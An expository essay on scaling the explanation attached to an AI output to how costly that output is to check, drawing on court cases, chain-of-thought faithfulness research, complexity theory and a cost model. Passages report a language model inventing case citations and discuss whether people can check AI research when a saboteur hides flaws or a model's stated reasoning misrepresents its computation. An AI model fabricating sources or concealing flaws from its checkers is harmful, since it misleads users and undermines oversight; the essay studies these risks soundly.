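# Matching the depth of an AI explanation to how easily the output can be checked

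## What does it mean to explain an AI output, and to check one?

Explainability is the extent to which people can find out how an AI system arrived at its output. Large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, compute each answer with billions of numerical parameters, and the companies that train them can trace only a fraction of that computation. Lawyers, doctors and programmers use the answers anyway, and people have long argued about how much explanation should come with them. One proposal is to give little explanation when the user can easily check the output, and more, or a different kind, when checking is slow or expensive.

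Two outputs that have appeared in American courts show the difference. One is a case citation, which gives the name of a case, where to find it, and a claim about what the court held. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, mention lawyers who filed a brief with six citations to cases that a language model had made up. The other is a damages figure from *In re Weber* (2024), a decision of the Surrogate's Court, Saratoga County, in New York. An expert witness had used Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot, to cross-check his estimate of what a trust lost by keeping a property in the Bahamas instead of selling it and investing the money. He could not recall his prompt. The court itself asked Copilot what $250,000 invested in a particular index fund at the end of 2004 would have become by January 2021. Copilot gave $949,070.97,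 $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000 on three court computers.

A reader can check the citation in a few minutes with a legal database, without knowing anything about the language model. If the case isn't there, the citation fails, and if it is, the reader can turn to the passage. The damages figure is in no database. To check it, a reader needs the starting sum, the dates, the fund's returns and the treatment of taxes and fees (the court heard no testimony on whether Copilot had considered taxes or fees). The reader also needs to know whether this was the right calculation to do. The court found that the expert's damages period started more than three years too early, because the trust did not own the property until 2008, so the figure would have been wrong even if Copilot's arithmetic had been perfect.

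### Checking one output, testing a system

Checking an output means deciding whether that one output is correct. Fok and Weld (2023) use "verification" in this sense in *In Search of Verifiability*. A check takes time, money and skill, and how much it takes depends on who is doing it.

Testing a system is different from checking a single output. The tester runs the system on many cases with known answers and counts the errors. A system that is right 99% of the time makes about ten errors in a thousand outputs, but the test result doesn't identify which ten. Counting errors separately for each kind of case helps somewhat. Fok and Weld's example is a camera's automatic exposure, which photographers know to override in snow. Even then, the counts only help people decide which outputs to check, and someone still has to check them.

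The court's three runs of Copilot were a small test of the system. The answers differed by about 0.3%, and at most one of them could be exactly right, so the court had grounds to doubt Copilot as a source of evidence. But the runs could not establish which figure, if any, was correct. Even if all three computers had given the same answer, it could have been wrong. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) makes a related distinction between repeating a decision and explaining it. In its example, a bank can perfectly rerun an automated money-laundering review and still not know why the system escalated the case. The bank would also not know whether the escalation was right.

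### Four things that can come with an output

Researchers who study language models usually define "explanation" narrowly. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the account of why and how the model produced a particular output. By that definition, a link to a judge's opinion is not an explanation, because it gives no information about the model. The proposal requires a broader definition, in which an explanation is any information that accompanies an output and bears on where it came from or whether it is right. Four kinds of explanation in this broader sense are relevant to the proposal.

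A *source pointer* is a reference to where a reader can look up a claim. Fok and Weld give the example of a system that answers "Ulm, Germany" when asked where Albert Einstein was born, and highlights the sentence in a biography that gives his birthplace. Reading that sentence settles the question if the reader trusts the biography. An invented case citation also has the form of a source pointer, so a reader can easily expose it by trying to look it up.

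A *worked trail* sets out the inputs, assumptions and steps behind an output so that a reader can test each one. In *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, a comment on *Weber*, the law professor Eric Goldman wrote that an expert who computes investment returns in Excel probably has to disclose the file so that the other side can see the assumptions and check the numbers. He saw no reason to treat a chatbot differently.

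A *system record* is evidence, from trials, validation studies or monitoring, of how often the system is right in similar cases. An example would be a published trial that tests DNA-matching software on samples of known origin. The Surrogate's Court complained that it had no such record for Copilot, either in general or as the expert had applied it. It contrasted this with an earlier New York case, *People v. Wakefield*, in which the courts admitted the results of DNA software after experts had explained its formulas and the peer-reviewed articles about it.

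A *mechanism account* describes what inside the model produced the output. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the answer while another computed its last digit, and the two combined to give 95.

Practitioners divide the field differently. The law firm Debevoise, in *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), lists five kinds of explainability, which don't match these four one-to-one.

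| Debevoise's kind | What it gives the reader | Nearest of the four |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Process | The steps that led to the output, and which of them people did | Worked trail, if it includes the prompts and inputs |
| Design | The model's purpose, training and main features | None; at best, background to a system record |
| Data | Where the training and operating data came from, and why they suit the task | Source pointer or worked trail for this output's inputs; otherwise background |
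| Model | The internal mechanisms that produced the output | Mechanism account |
| Rationale | The factors that weighed most heavily | A very short mechanism account, if true; part of a worked trail, if the reader can test the factors |

Debevoise applies the categories to the cover art of its post. The firm could document the process (a colleague's 20 minutes with ChatGPT-4o, with every prompt and draft) and say something about the design, but it could not say which training data the model had drawn on or why the model used that font. Debevoise concludes that this almost certainly doesn't matter for cover art. That seems right under the proposal, because anyone can look at a picture and judge whether it is good enough.

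Oddly, the list doesn't include a record of accuracy. Under "design," the firm cites GPT-4o's reputation as the best ChatGPT model for images rather than a measurement of its performance. The omission follows from the firm's definition of explainability as how easily someone can understand the process that generated an output, since an error rate is not part of that process. An expert could therefore supply all five kinds for a damages figure and still not give the Surrogate's Court the evidence of reliability it wanted.

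### Faithful accounts and useful ones

Much of the research on explanation concerns whether accounts of a model's reasoning are true. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties that people had tended to confuse: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process.

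Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought, the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer. Each step should make a difference, so that replacing it with its opposite would change the conclusion. The conclusion should depend on the stated reasons and not on, say, a hint in the prompt that the text never mentions. The text should disclose every critical cause. Finally, the reasoning should be sound by the standards of its field. This last condition fits awkwardly with the others, as Barez and colleagues partly concede, because an accurate report of bad reasoning is still accurate. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers estimate faithfulness through proxies that rest on differing assumptions.

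A reader who wants to know whether an answer is right needs an explanation that makes it easier to check, which may differ from an accurate account of how the model produced it. When Anthropic's researchers asked the model how it had got 95 for 36 + 59, it described the schoolbook method: add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens. That was a false description of the computation inside the model, but anyone with a pencil can follow the method and confirm the answer. The true account, with its two parallel pathways, doesn't help the reader decide whether 95 is correct. It is also slow to produce. In March 2025, Anthropic reported that understanding such a circuit took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of a few dozen words.

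Fok and Weld argue more generally that, for a single isolated decision, whether an explanation is faithful matters less than whether it lets the person verify the answer. Their example of a faithful but useless explanation is the full list of numerical weights in a large linear model.

A false account of how a model reached its output may make people less careful. Barez and colleagues consider a model that reaches a correct diagnosis by copying from similar cases in its training data, then justifies it with textbook medicine. They accept that the justification helps a doctor verify the diagnosis, but argue that it may also create too much trust and hide systematic errors that only show up in the actual computation. Both points seem correct. The doctor can test the textbook argument against this patient, but can't use it to judge how the model will do on the next patient, whose case may resemble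 nothing in the training data. A system record helps with that, and a mechanism account might too.

Reading a model's chain of thought is a poor substitute for an account of the mechanism behind its answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step mattered by restarting the model from that point, typically 50 times, and counting how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, two steps said almost the same thing, that there might be an error somewhere. The first had no effect, while the second raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to about 94%. Other language models asked to identify the important steps did much worse than measurement noise alone would explain. This is a problem for anyone who wants to learn from the text what influenced the model, but much less of one for someone checking a proof,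 who only needs to know whether each step follows.

Correct answers sometimes come with invalid reasoning, which is a problem for a reader who judges an answer by checking the reasoning behind it. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), models trained on grade-school mathematics produced invalid reasoning for 31.6% of their correct answers on the hardest problems. A reader who rejects every answer with faulty reasoning will reject some correct ones, and will then have to solve those problems from scratch. Checking the reasoning is therefore much more useful for confirming an answer than for refuting it.

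### Overreliance and complementary performance

Overreliance is accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that overreliance is a behaviour, whereas trust is a state of mind, so someone can rely on an answer without trusting it. For example, a programmer may doubt a chatbot's code but paste it in anyway to meet a deadline. Under-reliance is rejecting an answer that was right, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as avoiding both errors.

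Fok and Weld object to grading people by outcomes in this way. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time on some task and the AI is right 99.999% of the time. Deferring to the AI is sensible, but the person is marked down under the outcome definition on the rare occasion when the AI errs. Fok and Weld would rather ask whether the AI was *expected* to do better. Their objection is fair if the aim is to judge the person, but the outcome definition is still the useful one for counting the wrong answers people accepted, as long as nobody reads the count as blame.

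Complementary performance means that a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. When the AI is weak, this depends on the person being able to check its answers. Suppose that the AI is right with probability *a*, that the person working alone is right with probability *h*, and that the person can always tell whether the AI's answer is correct. The person keeps the AI's right answers and solves the rest, so the pair is right with probability *a* + (1 − *a*)*h*. Fok and Weld calculate that an AI that is right only 10% of the time would raise a person's accuracy from 80% to 82%, or from 50% to 55%. (The formula assumes that people do as well on the questions the AI gets wrong as on the others, which is often false.) Without the ability to check, people at either level of accuracy would do worse by following this AI's answers than by working alone.

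In practice, the gains from combining people and AI have been small. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes human-AI teams as often doing worse than one of the parties alone. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 420 people to answer questions on knowledge, long documents and detecting deception, and compared them with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. Sending each question to the person or the model, according to how confident each was, gave 69.3% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for the model alone. The people were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect routing could have added at most 8.9 percentage points to the model's accuracy.

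Xu and colleagues then took the questions on which the model was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The model scored 37.7%, a difference of less than one question on the 122-question test set. Human accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model's suggestions were correct and by 5.3 points where they were wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. The explanations seem to have led people to accept the model's answers without making them much better at catching its mistakes.

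### The proposal, and what would count against it

The proposal is that the amount and kind of explanation required for an AI output should depend on how much effort it takes a person to check that output. It relies on Fok and Weld's theory that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people verify answers, and it weighs the effort an explanation takes against the effort of checking.

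The case for matching an explanation's depth to how easily the output can be checked would be weaker if people ignored even easy checks. There is some sign that they do. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which people who got sources with a chatbot's answers clicked on any of them only 22–28% of the time. In the paper's own experiment, 208 crowdworkers saw an AI system's verdicts on factual claims, with the underlying documents one click away in the same window. Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as their most useful source, whether the AI was right or wrong. This suggests that ease of access matters, as the proposal predicts. But when the system also gave an explanation in prose, people consulted the documents less. If that pattern is general, adding a step-by-step explanation could sometimes reduce the checking that a pointer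 to the source would have prompted.

The proposal would also be weaker if explanations that don't make an output easier to check, such as a list of the words that most influenced the model, improved decisions as reliably as explanations that do. And the rule would be hard to apply if the effort of checking varied so much between readers that nobody could set a requirement in advance. For example, an accountant can test a damages spreadsheet in an afternoon, but a juror may learn nothing from it.

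Some reasons for wanting an explanation are unrelated to whether the output is correct, as when a bank must tell a mortgage applicant why it rejected them. These reasons limit where the proposal applies, but they don't show that it is wrong about checking.

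## When is checking an answer easier than producing it?

Graph 3-colouring is a standard example in complexity theory, the study of how much work problems take, of a problem whose answer is slow to find but quick to check. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines called edges. A 3-colouring gives each point one of three colours so that no edge joins two points of the same colour. Fitting exams into three time slots is the same problem, with exams as points and an edge between any two exams that share a student. If a graph has 100 points and 250 edges, a person can check a proposed colouring with 250 comparisons. To find a valid one, they would have to search among 3¹⁰⁰ ways to assign the colours, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Good algorithms skip nearly all of these, and software can often solve a graph this small, but no known algorithm is fast on every large graph.

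Nobody knows whether finding a colouring has to be slow. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can confirm a correct solution in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It is in the class P if a computer can also solve it that fast. Most complexity theorists believe that P and NP differ. If they were the same, 3-colouring would be fast to solve in this sense. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-generated proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes it as a long-standing warm-up for the original problem. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026), in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, thinks solving P versus NP needs techniques that AI won't come up with on its own, though he has given up predicting what AI will prove next.

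Finding a colouring became faster in theory in October 2026, when OpenAI's AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, according to which 3-SAT, a logic puzzle about true-or-false variables, takes time exponential in the number of variables. A colouring problem with *n* points can be written as a 3-SAT puzzle with 3*n* variables, one for each pairing of a point with a colour, so the new algorithm works for colouring too. The algorithm makes no difference in practice. Szeider worked out in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could hold.

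### Certificates

A certificate is extra information that lets someone check an answer far faster than they could find it. A colouring is a certificate for the answer "yes, this graph has a 3-colouring". If the graph has 250 edges, checking the colouring takes the same 250 comparisons whether it came from a chatbot or a mathematician. John D. Cook gives a more familiar example in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024). Courses on differential equations teach solution techniques without justifying them, and students can still use these techniques because they can substitute the solution back into the equation to see whether it works. Cook thinks an unreliable AI is fine for tasks like this.

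The answer "no", meaning that a graph has no 3-colouring, is harder to check. Sometimes a small pattern in the graph proves it. Four points that all have edges to each other need four colours. So does a ring of five points that all have edges to a sixth, because the sixth point uses up one colour and the other two can't alternate around a ring of odd length. But many graphs with no 3-colouring contain no small pattern of this sort, and nobody knows a type of certificate that would be short for all of them. If one existed, the complexity classes NP and co-NP would be equal, which most theorists doubt. A complete record of the failed search would prove that no 3-colouring exists, but it could be as long as the search itself.

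Some questions have one answer that is easy to confirm and an opposite answer that isn't. This one-sided checkability affects how much explanation an output needs. A program that outputs a graph colouring doesn't have to output anything else, because the user can check it directly. If it outputs "no colouring exists", the user has nothing to test and needs either a log of the search or a record of how often the program is right. Similarly, a lawyer can confirm a flagged misquotation in a minute, but has to look up every quotation to confirm that a brief contains no misquotations. Other questions have answers that can be checked either way. For example, two factors show that a number isn't prime, and a short certificate can show that a number is prime.

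Proof assistants, such as Lean and Rocq, make some long chains of reasoning easy to check. These programs test every step of a proof written in a formal language, so they will reject a faulty proof written by an AI. The remaining worry in Cook's *Automation and Validation* is that people will prove the wrong thing, which he considers much more likely than a bug in the proof assistant. While working for Amazon's drone programme, he looked into collision-avoidance software that came with a formal proof. The proof assumed, among other things, that two objects fly at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude. Cook remarks that nobody would need the software if such assumptions held.

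### How Wei sorts tasks by ease of checking

Most tasks have nothing as neat as a certificate. Jason Wei's 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives examples that range from very easy to very hard to check. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and almost no time to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and reading someone else's data-processing program closely enough to be sure it works takes about as much work as writing it. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people in general would take years.

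How much easier an answer is to check than to produce depends on what the checker is looking for and how certain they need to be. Wei counts a website like Instagram as easy to check because any layperson can quickly see whether it works. But a layperson who sees the photos load still can't tell whether the site leaks passwords. Multiplying two 900-digit numbers by hand takes about 810,000 single-digit multiplications, while checking the product by casting out nines takes about 3,600 additions. That check catches roughly eight in nine random errors, but it never detects two swapped digits. Cook calls tests of this kind consistency checks, which all correct answers pass, along with some wrong ones.

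People can also make checking easier by preparing in advance. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics competition and a set of tests for a programming problem, though tests only cover the cases that someone thought to include. Preparation doesn't always make checking trivial. A list of famous Dutch footballers helps with the question "Name a Dutch soccer player", but a correct answer may not be on it. Preparation also takes time. If an answer key takes *K* hours to make and each answer then takes *c* hours to check, checking *N* answers takes *K*/*N* + *c* hours per answer. Preparing is worthwhile for an exam with a thousand candidates, but not for a damages figure that will come up in one lawsuit.

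Wei is mainly interested in training. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training an AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. (He offers no measurement, so "proportional" is loose.) He lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
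4. The result of the check tracks the quality of the solution closely.
5. It is easy to rank solutions from better to worse.

These properties matter because an AI in training makes a huge number of attempts and learns from the score of each. A person checking a single output has little use for the third and fifth, but needs the other three.

If Wei is right, AI will tend to be most reliable where its work is easiest to check. Mathematics fits this pattern so far. Fortnow wrote in 2022 that AI was a long way from filling in the details of one of his informal proofs and verifying it, and less than five years later AI models were finding the proofs themselves. This pattern would be a reason to concentrate explanation on outputs that are hard to check, since more of them will be wrong. But a task that is easy for the developer to check may be hard for the user, because the developer may have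 an answer key, while the user is usually asking because they don't know the answer.

### A counterexample anyone can check

In July 2026, AI helped settle a famous problem in algebra with an answer that takes minutes to check. The problem, the Jacobian conjecture, is about maps that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. Each map has a Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches volume around each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map sends points that are close enough together to different places. The conjecture was that the map then sends *all* points to different places, so a second polynomial map can undo it.

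Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on social media that this was false, as Monash Lens reported in *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. He had found a counterexample in three dimensions with the company's model Fable. It sends the point (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the point with these coordinates:

- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
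- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

To verify the counterexample, a reader has to check two things. First, the Jacobian determinant must be a nonzero constant. It is −2 everywhere, which a reader can confirm with lengthy calculus or algebra software. Second, the map must send two different points to the same place. School arithmetic is enough to show that (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, for instance, the last coordinate of the output is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked all of this in the proof assistant Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement.

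Finding the map was harder than checking it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) counts the coefficients that must be zero for the determinant to be constant. His formula gives 1,329 (the 1,299 printed in his post is an arithmetic slip). The map consists of three polynomials, and a typical polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao thinks a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find the map.

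Mathematicians could accept the counterexample without an explanation from Fable, but they still wanted an explanation so that they could understand the mathematics. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, identifies simple properties that account for which combinations of variables appear in the formulas, but leaves the coefficients as an open problem. Tao goes further and rebuilds the map, including its coefficients, by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A typical cubic polynomial splits into such a pair in three ways, which is why the map can send three points to the same place. He still has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for one step.

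The answer was easy to check because it was a counterexample. If Fable had concluded that the conjecture was true in three dimensions, it would have needed a proof covering every possible map. The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis was closer to that case, since it required proving that an algorithm is fast on every large input. Xu Yue (2026) reports in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* that Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed the hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi in 1999, called OpenAI's first text completely unreadable. He and other experts produced a clearer version before the release, and further review is planned into 2027. The proof came with a version that Lean had checked, but a person still had to confirm that the statement in Lean was the intended one. Szeider confirmed that it was, though for a slightly weaker bound than the paper's.

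### Is checking easier in general?

Some AI safety researchers hope to delegate research to AI systems and check the results, so it matters to them how often checking an answer is easier than producing it. In the LessWrong post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth argued that people conclude too much from P versus NP. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. If P and NP differ, it follows only that checking is easier than solving for some of these problems.

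His counterexample is writing a computer program that halts, meaning it eventually stops. This is easy, since an empty program halts. But no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it halts.

One commenter replied that the customer can refuse hard cases. A customer who orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one that measures 6.0000001 inches can ask for a taller pile instead of finding a better ruler. Likewise, a customer can send back any program that doesn't obviously halt. Other commenters said that whoever writes the program should also supply a proof that it halts.

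The second reply matters more for the question of explanation, as another example from the discussion shows. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large primes, but a person who sees only the product would have to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors, which is extremely hard. The person who did the multiplication already has the two primes and can make the check easy by including them as a certificate.

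Wentworth answered that checking becomes hard when someone may be trying to fool the checker. He argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. If the penalty for missing one were death, almost nobody would feel competent to review. His opponent replied that nobody would feel competent to write papers on those terms either, and that delegation only requires a meaningful chance of catching fraud. The opponent agreed that a saboteur can hide a flaw in one place while the checker has to search everywhere. But once someone points to the flaw, others can usually confirm it. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike makes the same point about bugs and proposes that a second language model find possible bugs for a person to confirm. Debate between AIs builds on a similar idea.

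That helps with the flaws the second model finds. But another commenter objected that people want to know the code does exactly what they intended, and fixing one bug after another never establishes this. The colouring problem was one-sided in the same way. The objection seems right, although a reviewer with a good record of finding planted bugs gives some evidence that few remain.

Wentworth also suspected that some flaws are hard to recognise even after someone points them out. People would rarely notice such flaws, so the lack of known examples proves little. The reply was that one can look for flaws that take ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and for flaws in fields where the truth eventually comes out. In software security, for example, someone who claims to have found a hole can demonstrate it by breaking in. This reply works well for software but is less helpful for a twenty-year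 economic forecast.

In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guessed that his main disagreement with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano was over whether checking is generally easy. Commenters objected that Christiano claimed only that checking is *easier* than producing. The distinction matters for deciding how much explanation to require, because a check that takes 100 hours may be a tenth of the work of producing the answer and still take far longer than the reader has.

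### Who pays for checking research papers

Scientific papers are often in that position. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a graduate student in 1985 on a handwritten proof by Johan Håstad. He checked every step but then could not tell his adviser what the idea was. He gave up on fully understanding some other famous proofs and trusted their authors and other readers.

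Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* that much of the work of checking a paper comes from its being written as prose. A reviewer can often get a first impression of whether a result is new or important from the abstract and a figure. To judge whether it is valid, the reviewer has to find the central claims, match each one with its evidence, work out the unstated assumptions and test whether the evidence supports the claim. The author had some understanding of how these connect but wrote it up as a narrative, so each reader has to reconstruct the connections. An author who relied on AI to write the paper may never have had that understanding.

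AI has made papers easier to produce without making them correspondingly easier to check. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) points out that if researchers submit *k* times as many papers and reviewers have no more time, each paper gets about 1/*k* of the attention. Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, cites publishers' figures showing that submissions to Elsevier rose by about 20% in 2025, to more than 4.2 million. In one large submission system, the share of review invitations that reviewers accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024. Most of that fall can't be due to chatbots, which were not in wide use until the end of 2022. Invitations also more than doubled over the period, so the lower share doesn't mean that reviewers did less in total.

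Achim's own contribution is a mathematical model of how the problem could get worse. Ambitious papers used to take a lot of effort to write, so editors could infer something about a researcher's quality from a paper's scope. When papers become easier to produce, weaker researchers can imitate stronger ones. Editors then spend more of their reviewers' time on weak work, and reviewers offer less time because they see less point in reviewing. In the model, once research becomes easy enough to produce, making it easier still can reduce verified knowledge, even if editors respond as well as possible. Achim doesn't estimate how close science is to that point. If editors can observe quality directly, easier production does no harm to verified knowledge in the model.

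The work of checking falls partly on the people who use AI. In a survey that Achim cites, 46% of the scientists who said AI saved them time spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) describes the checking that authors skip as a debt that passes to reviewers, who can't realistically reconstruct every AI-assisted analysis. Reviewers can use AI too, but agreement between two models is not independent confirmation. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) adds that papers written with the same AI share its errors. It also warns that an AI reviewer that favours papers agreeing with its own answer will filter out the ones that could correct it.

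Ma would move some of the work back to authors, who would publish a "blueprint" alongside each paper. This is a diagram that links each claim to its evidence and assumptions, so that a reader can test one link at a time. If a blueprint takes the author *b* hours and saves each of *N* readers *s* hours, it saves time overall when *Ns* is greater than *b*. A widely used result would easily meet that condition, but a paper that only three reviewers ever check closely might not, and its author would still have to do the extra work.

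## How much explanation should an output carry, given the cost of checking it?

Under an older rule, the more harm a wrong output would do, the more explanation it needs. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI wrote in 2019 that the need for explanation is "highly dependent on the context and the severity of the consequences" of an error. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a sliding scale. After a serious accident, a detailed explanation can show who was responsible and help prevent another, but few people would benefit from a detailed explanation of a Netflix recommendation.

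The effort of producing an explanation can outweigh its benefit. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) point out that a doctor who explained every diagnosis to another doctor might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients. Hospitals ask this of new doctors but not of experienced ones, who make fewer errors and whose time is worth more. A manufacturer required to make its smart toaster explain why the bread was ready might drop the smart feature. Doshi-Velez and colleagues find that society tends to demand an explanation under three conditions: the decision affects someone other than the person who made it, someone can act on an error if it is found, and there is some reason to suspect one.

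Beaudouin and colleagues list seven costs of explanation: designing it, losing accuracy, storing logs, exposing trade secrets, helping fraudsters, committing to the same reasons in future cases, and slowing innovation. They would require an explanation only where its benefits to society exceed its costs. Their list omits the time a reader spends using the explanation. They say the reader's expertise and time should affect the choice of explanation, but they don't work out how.

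Basing the depth of an explanation on the stakes, without considering the reader's time, gives odd results for case citations. A made-up case in a brief can do serious harm, so this rule calls for a detailed explanation, even though the reader only has to look the case up to check that it exists.

### A model of the choice

Suppose that someone receives an AI output that is wrong with probability *p*. Accepting a wrong output costs *L*, and doing the task again without the AI costs *R*. The person can also get an explanation, which costs *k* to produce and *c* to use in a check. The check finds an error that is there with probability *d*, the catch rate. The person has three options, with these expected costs:

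- Accept the output unchecked: *pL*
- Redo the task: *R*
- Check the output: *k* + *c* + *pdR* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*

Someone who checks always pays for the explanation and the check. With probability *pd* the output is wrong and the check reveals it, so the person redoes the task. With probability *p*(1 − *d*) the output is wrong and the check misses the error. Subtracting the cost of checking from the cost of accepting shows that checking is cheaper when

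*pd*(*L* − *R*) > *k* + *c*.

The left side is the chance of finding an error multiplied by what finding it saves. The three conditions from Doshi-Velez and colleagues affect this side. A reason to suspect an error raises *p*, harm to other people adds to *L*, and if nobody can act on the discovery, finding the error saves nothing. The stakes rule uses *L* and *k*. The model adds *c* and *d*, which depend on both the reader and the explanation.

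No single paper states the model in this form, but its parts are published. One comes from *GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI study of AI on professional tasks. Experts took an average of 404 minutes ($361 in wages) to do one of its 220 tasks and 109 minutes ($86) to review an AI's attempt. *GDPval* assumes that the expert reviews each attempt and redoes the task whenever the AI's work is worse than a professional's. The AI saves money only if more than about 24% of its attempts pass (86/361). GPT-4o passed on 12.5% and made the work more expensive. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, passed on 39% and saved about $54 per task.

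That calculation has no *L* because it assumes reviewers miss nothing. *GDPval* acknowledges that it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Experts rated roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, or about 1.8% of its attempts. If reviewers missed a tenth of these catastrophic failures, an average loss of $30,000 per missed failure would cancel the saving.

The statistician W. E. Deming derived a rule for when factories should inspect incoming parts, and the engineer Emmanuel Papadakis tested it on several manufacturing cases. Under this rule, a factory should inspect either every part or none, depending on how the share of defective parts compares with the costs. The inequality above similarly implies that if a check is worthwhile for one output, it is worthwhile for every output with the same *p*, *L* and costs.

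### A citation and a damages figure

The two kinds of output from the start show how the model works. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

For the case citation, suppose there is a 5% chance of an error, accepting an error loses $10,000, and redoing the research costs $400. A source pointer costs nothing extra to produce, and looking up the case costs $10 of the reader's time and catches 95% of errors. A worked trail, which also sets out the search and the reasoning that connects the case to the argument, costs $20 to produce and $100 to check, and catches 98%.

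For the damages figure, the chance of an error is 20%, the loss from an error is $1,000,000, and a fresh analysis costs $60,000. One explanation is a narrative, a few pages of prose about the method. It costs nothing extra to produce and $2,000 to read, but the reader can't test the numbers and catches only 30% of errors. The other is a workbook with every input and formula, which costs $1,000 to prepare and $15,000 to check, and lets an accountant catch 90% of errors.

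| Expected cost | Citation | Damages figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept unchecked | $500 | $200,000 |
| Redo without the AI | $400 | $60,000 |
| Check with the lighter explanation | $54 (pointer) | $145,600 (narrative) |
| Check with the fuller explanation | about $150 (worked trail) | $46,800 (workbook) |

The pointer is best for the citation, and the workbook is best for the damages figure. The narrative costs less than accepting the damages figure without checking it, but far more than redoing the analysis. The missed errors alone cost $140,000 on average. Even a free check would have to catch more than about 74% of errors in the damages figure to cost less than redoing the analysis.

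The stakes rule is right that higher stakes call for more explanation, but in the citation example the loss from an error has to grow more than sevenfold before anything deeper than a pointer is worth having. With the other numbers fixed, a reader should accept the citation unchecked if an error would cost less than about $610. A pointer is best from there up to about $74,000, and the worked trail is best up to about $260,000. Beyond that, the reader should redo the research.

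The results also depend on who checks the work. Someone who can't read a spreadsheet might spend the same $15,000 of time on the workbook and catch 10% of the errors. The expected cost would then be $197,200, barely less than the cost of accepting the figure unchecked.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that nobody rejects a correct output and that redoing the task always gives the right answer. False alarms make checking less attractive because they lead to unnecessary work. In the damages example, if the accountant wrongly rejected more than 27.5% of correct figures, redoing the analysis every time would be cheaper. Errors in the redone work make checking more attractive. If a fresh analysis had a 5% chance of an equally costly error, redoing it every time would cost $110,000 on average, compared with $55,800 for checking the workbook.

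Demanding an explanation can also change *p*, the chance of an error. The loss of accuracy that Beaudouin and colleagues list is one example, and researchers have measured it when a model had to write programs in a form people could check. The workbook would still take less work than redoing the analysis unless requiring it raised *p* from 20% to more than about 29%.

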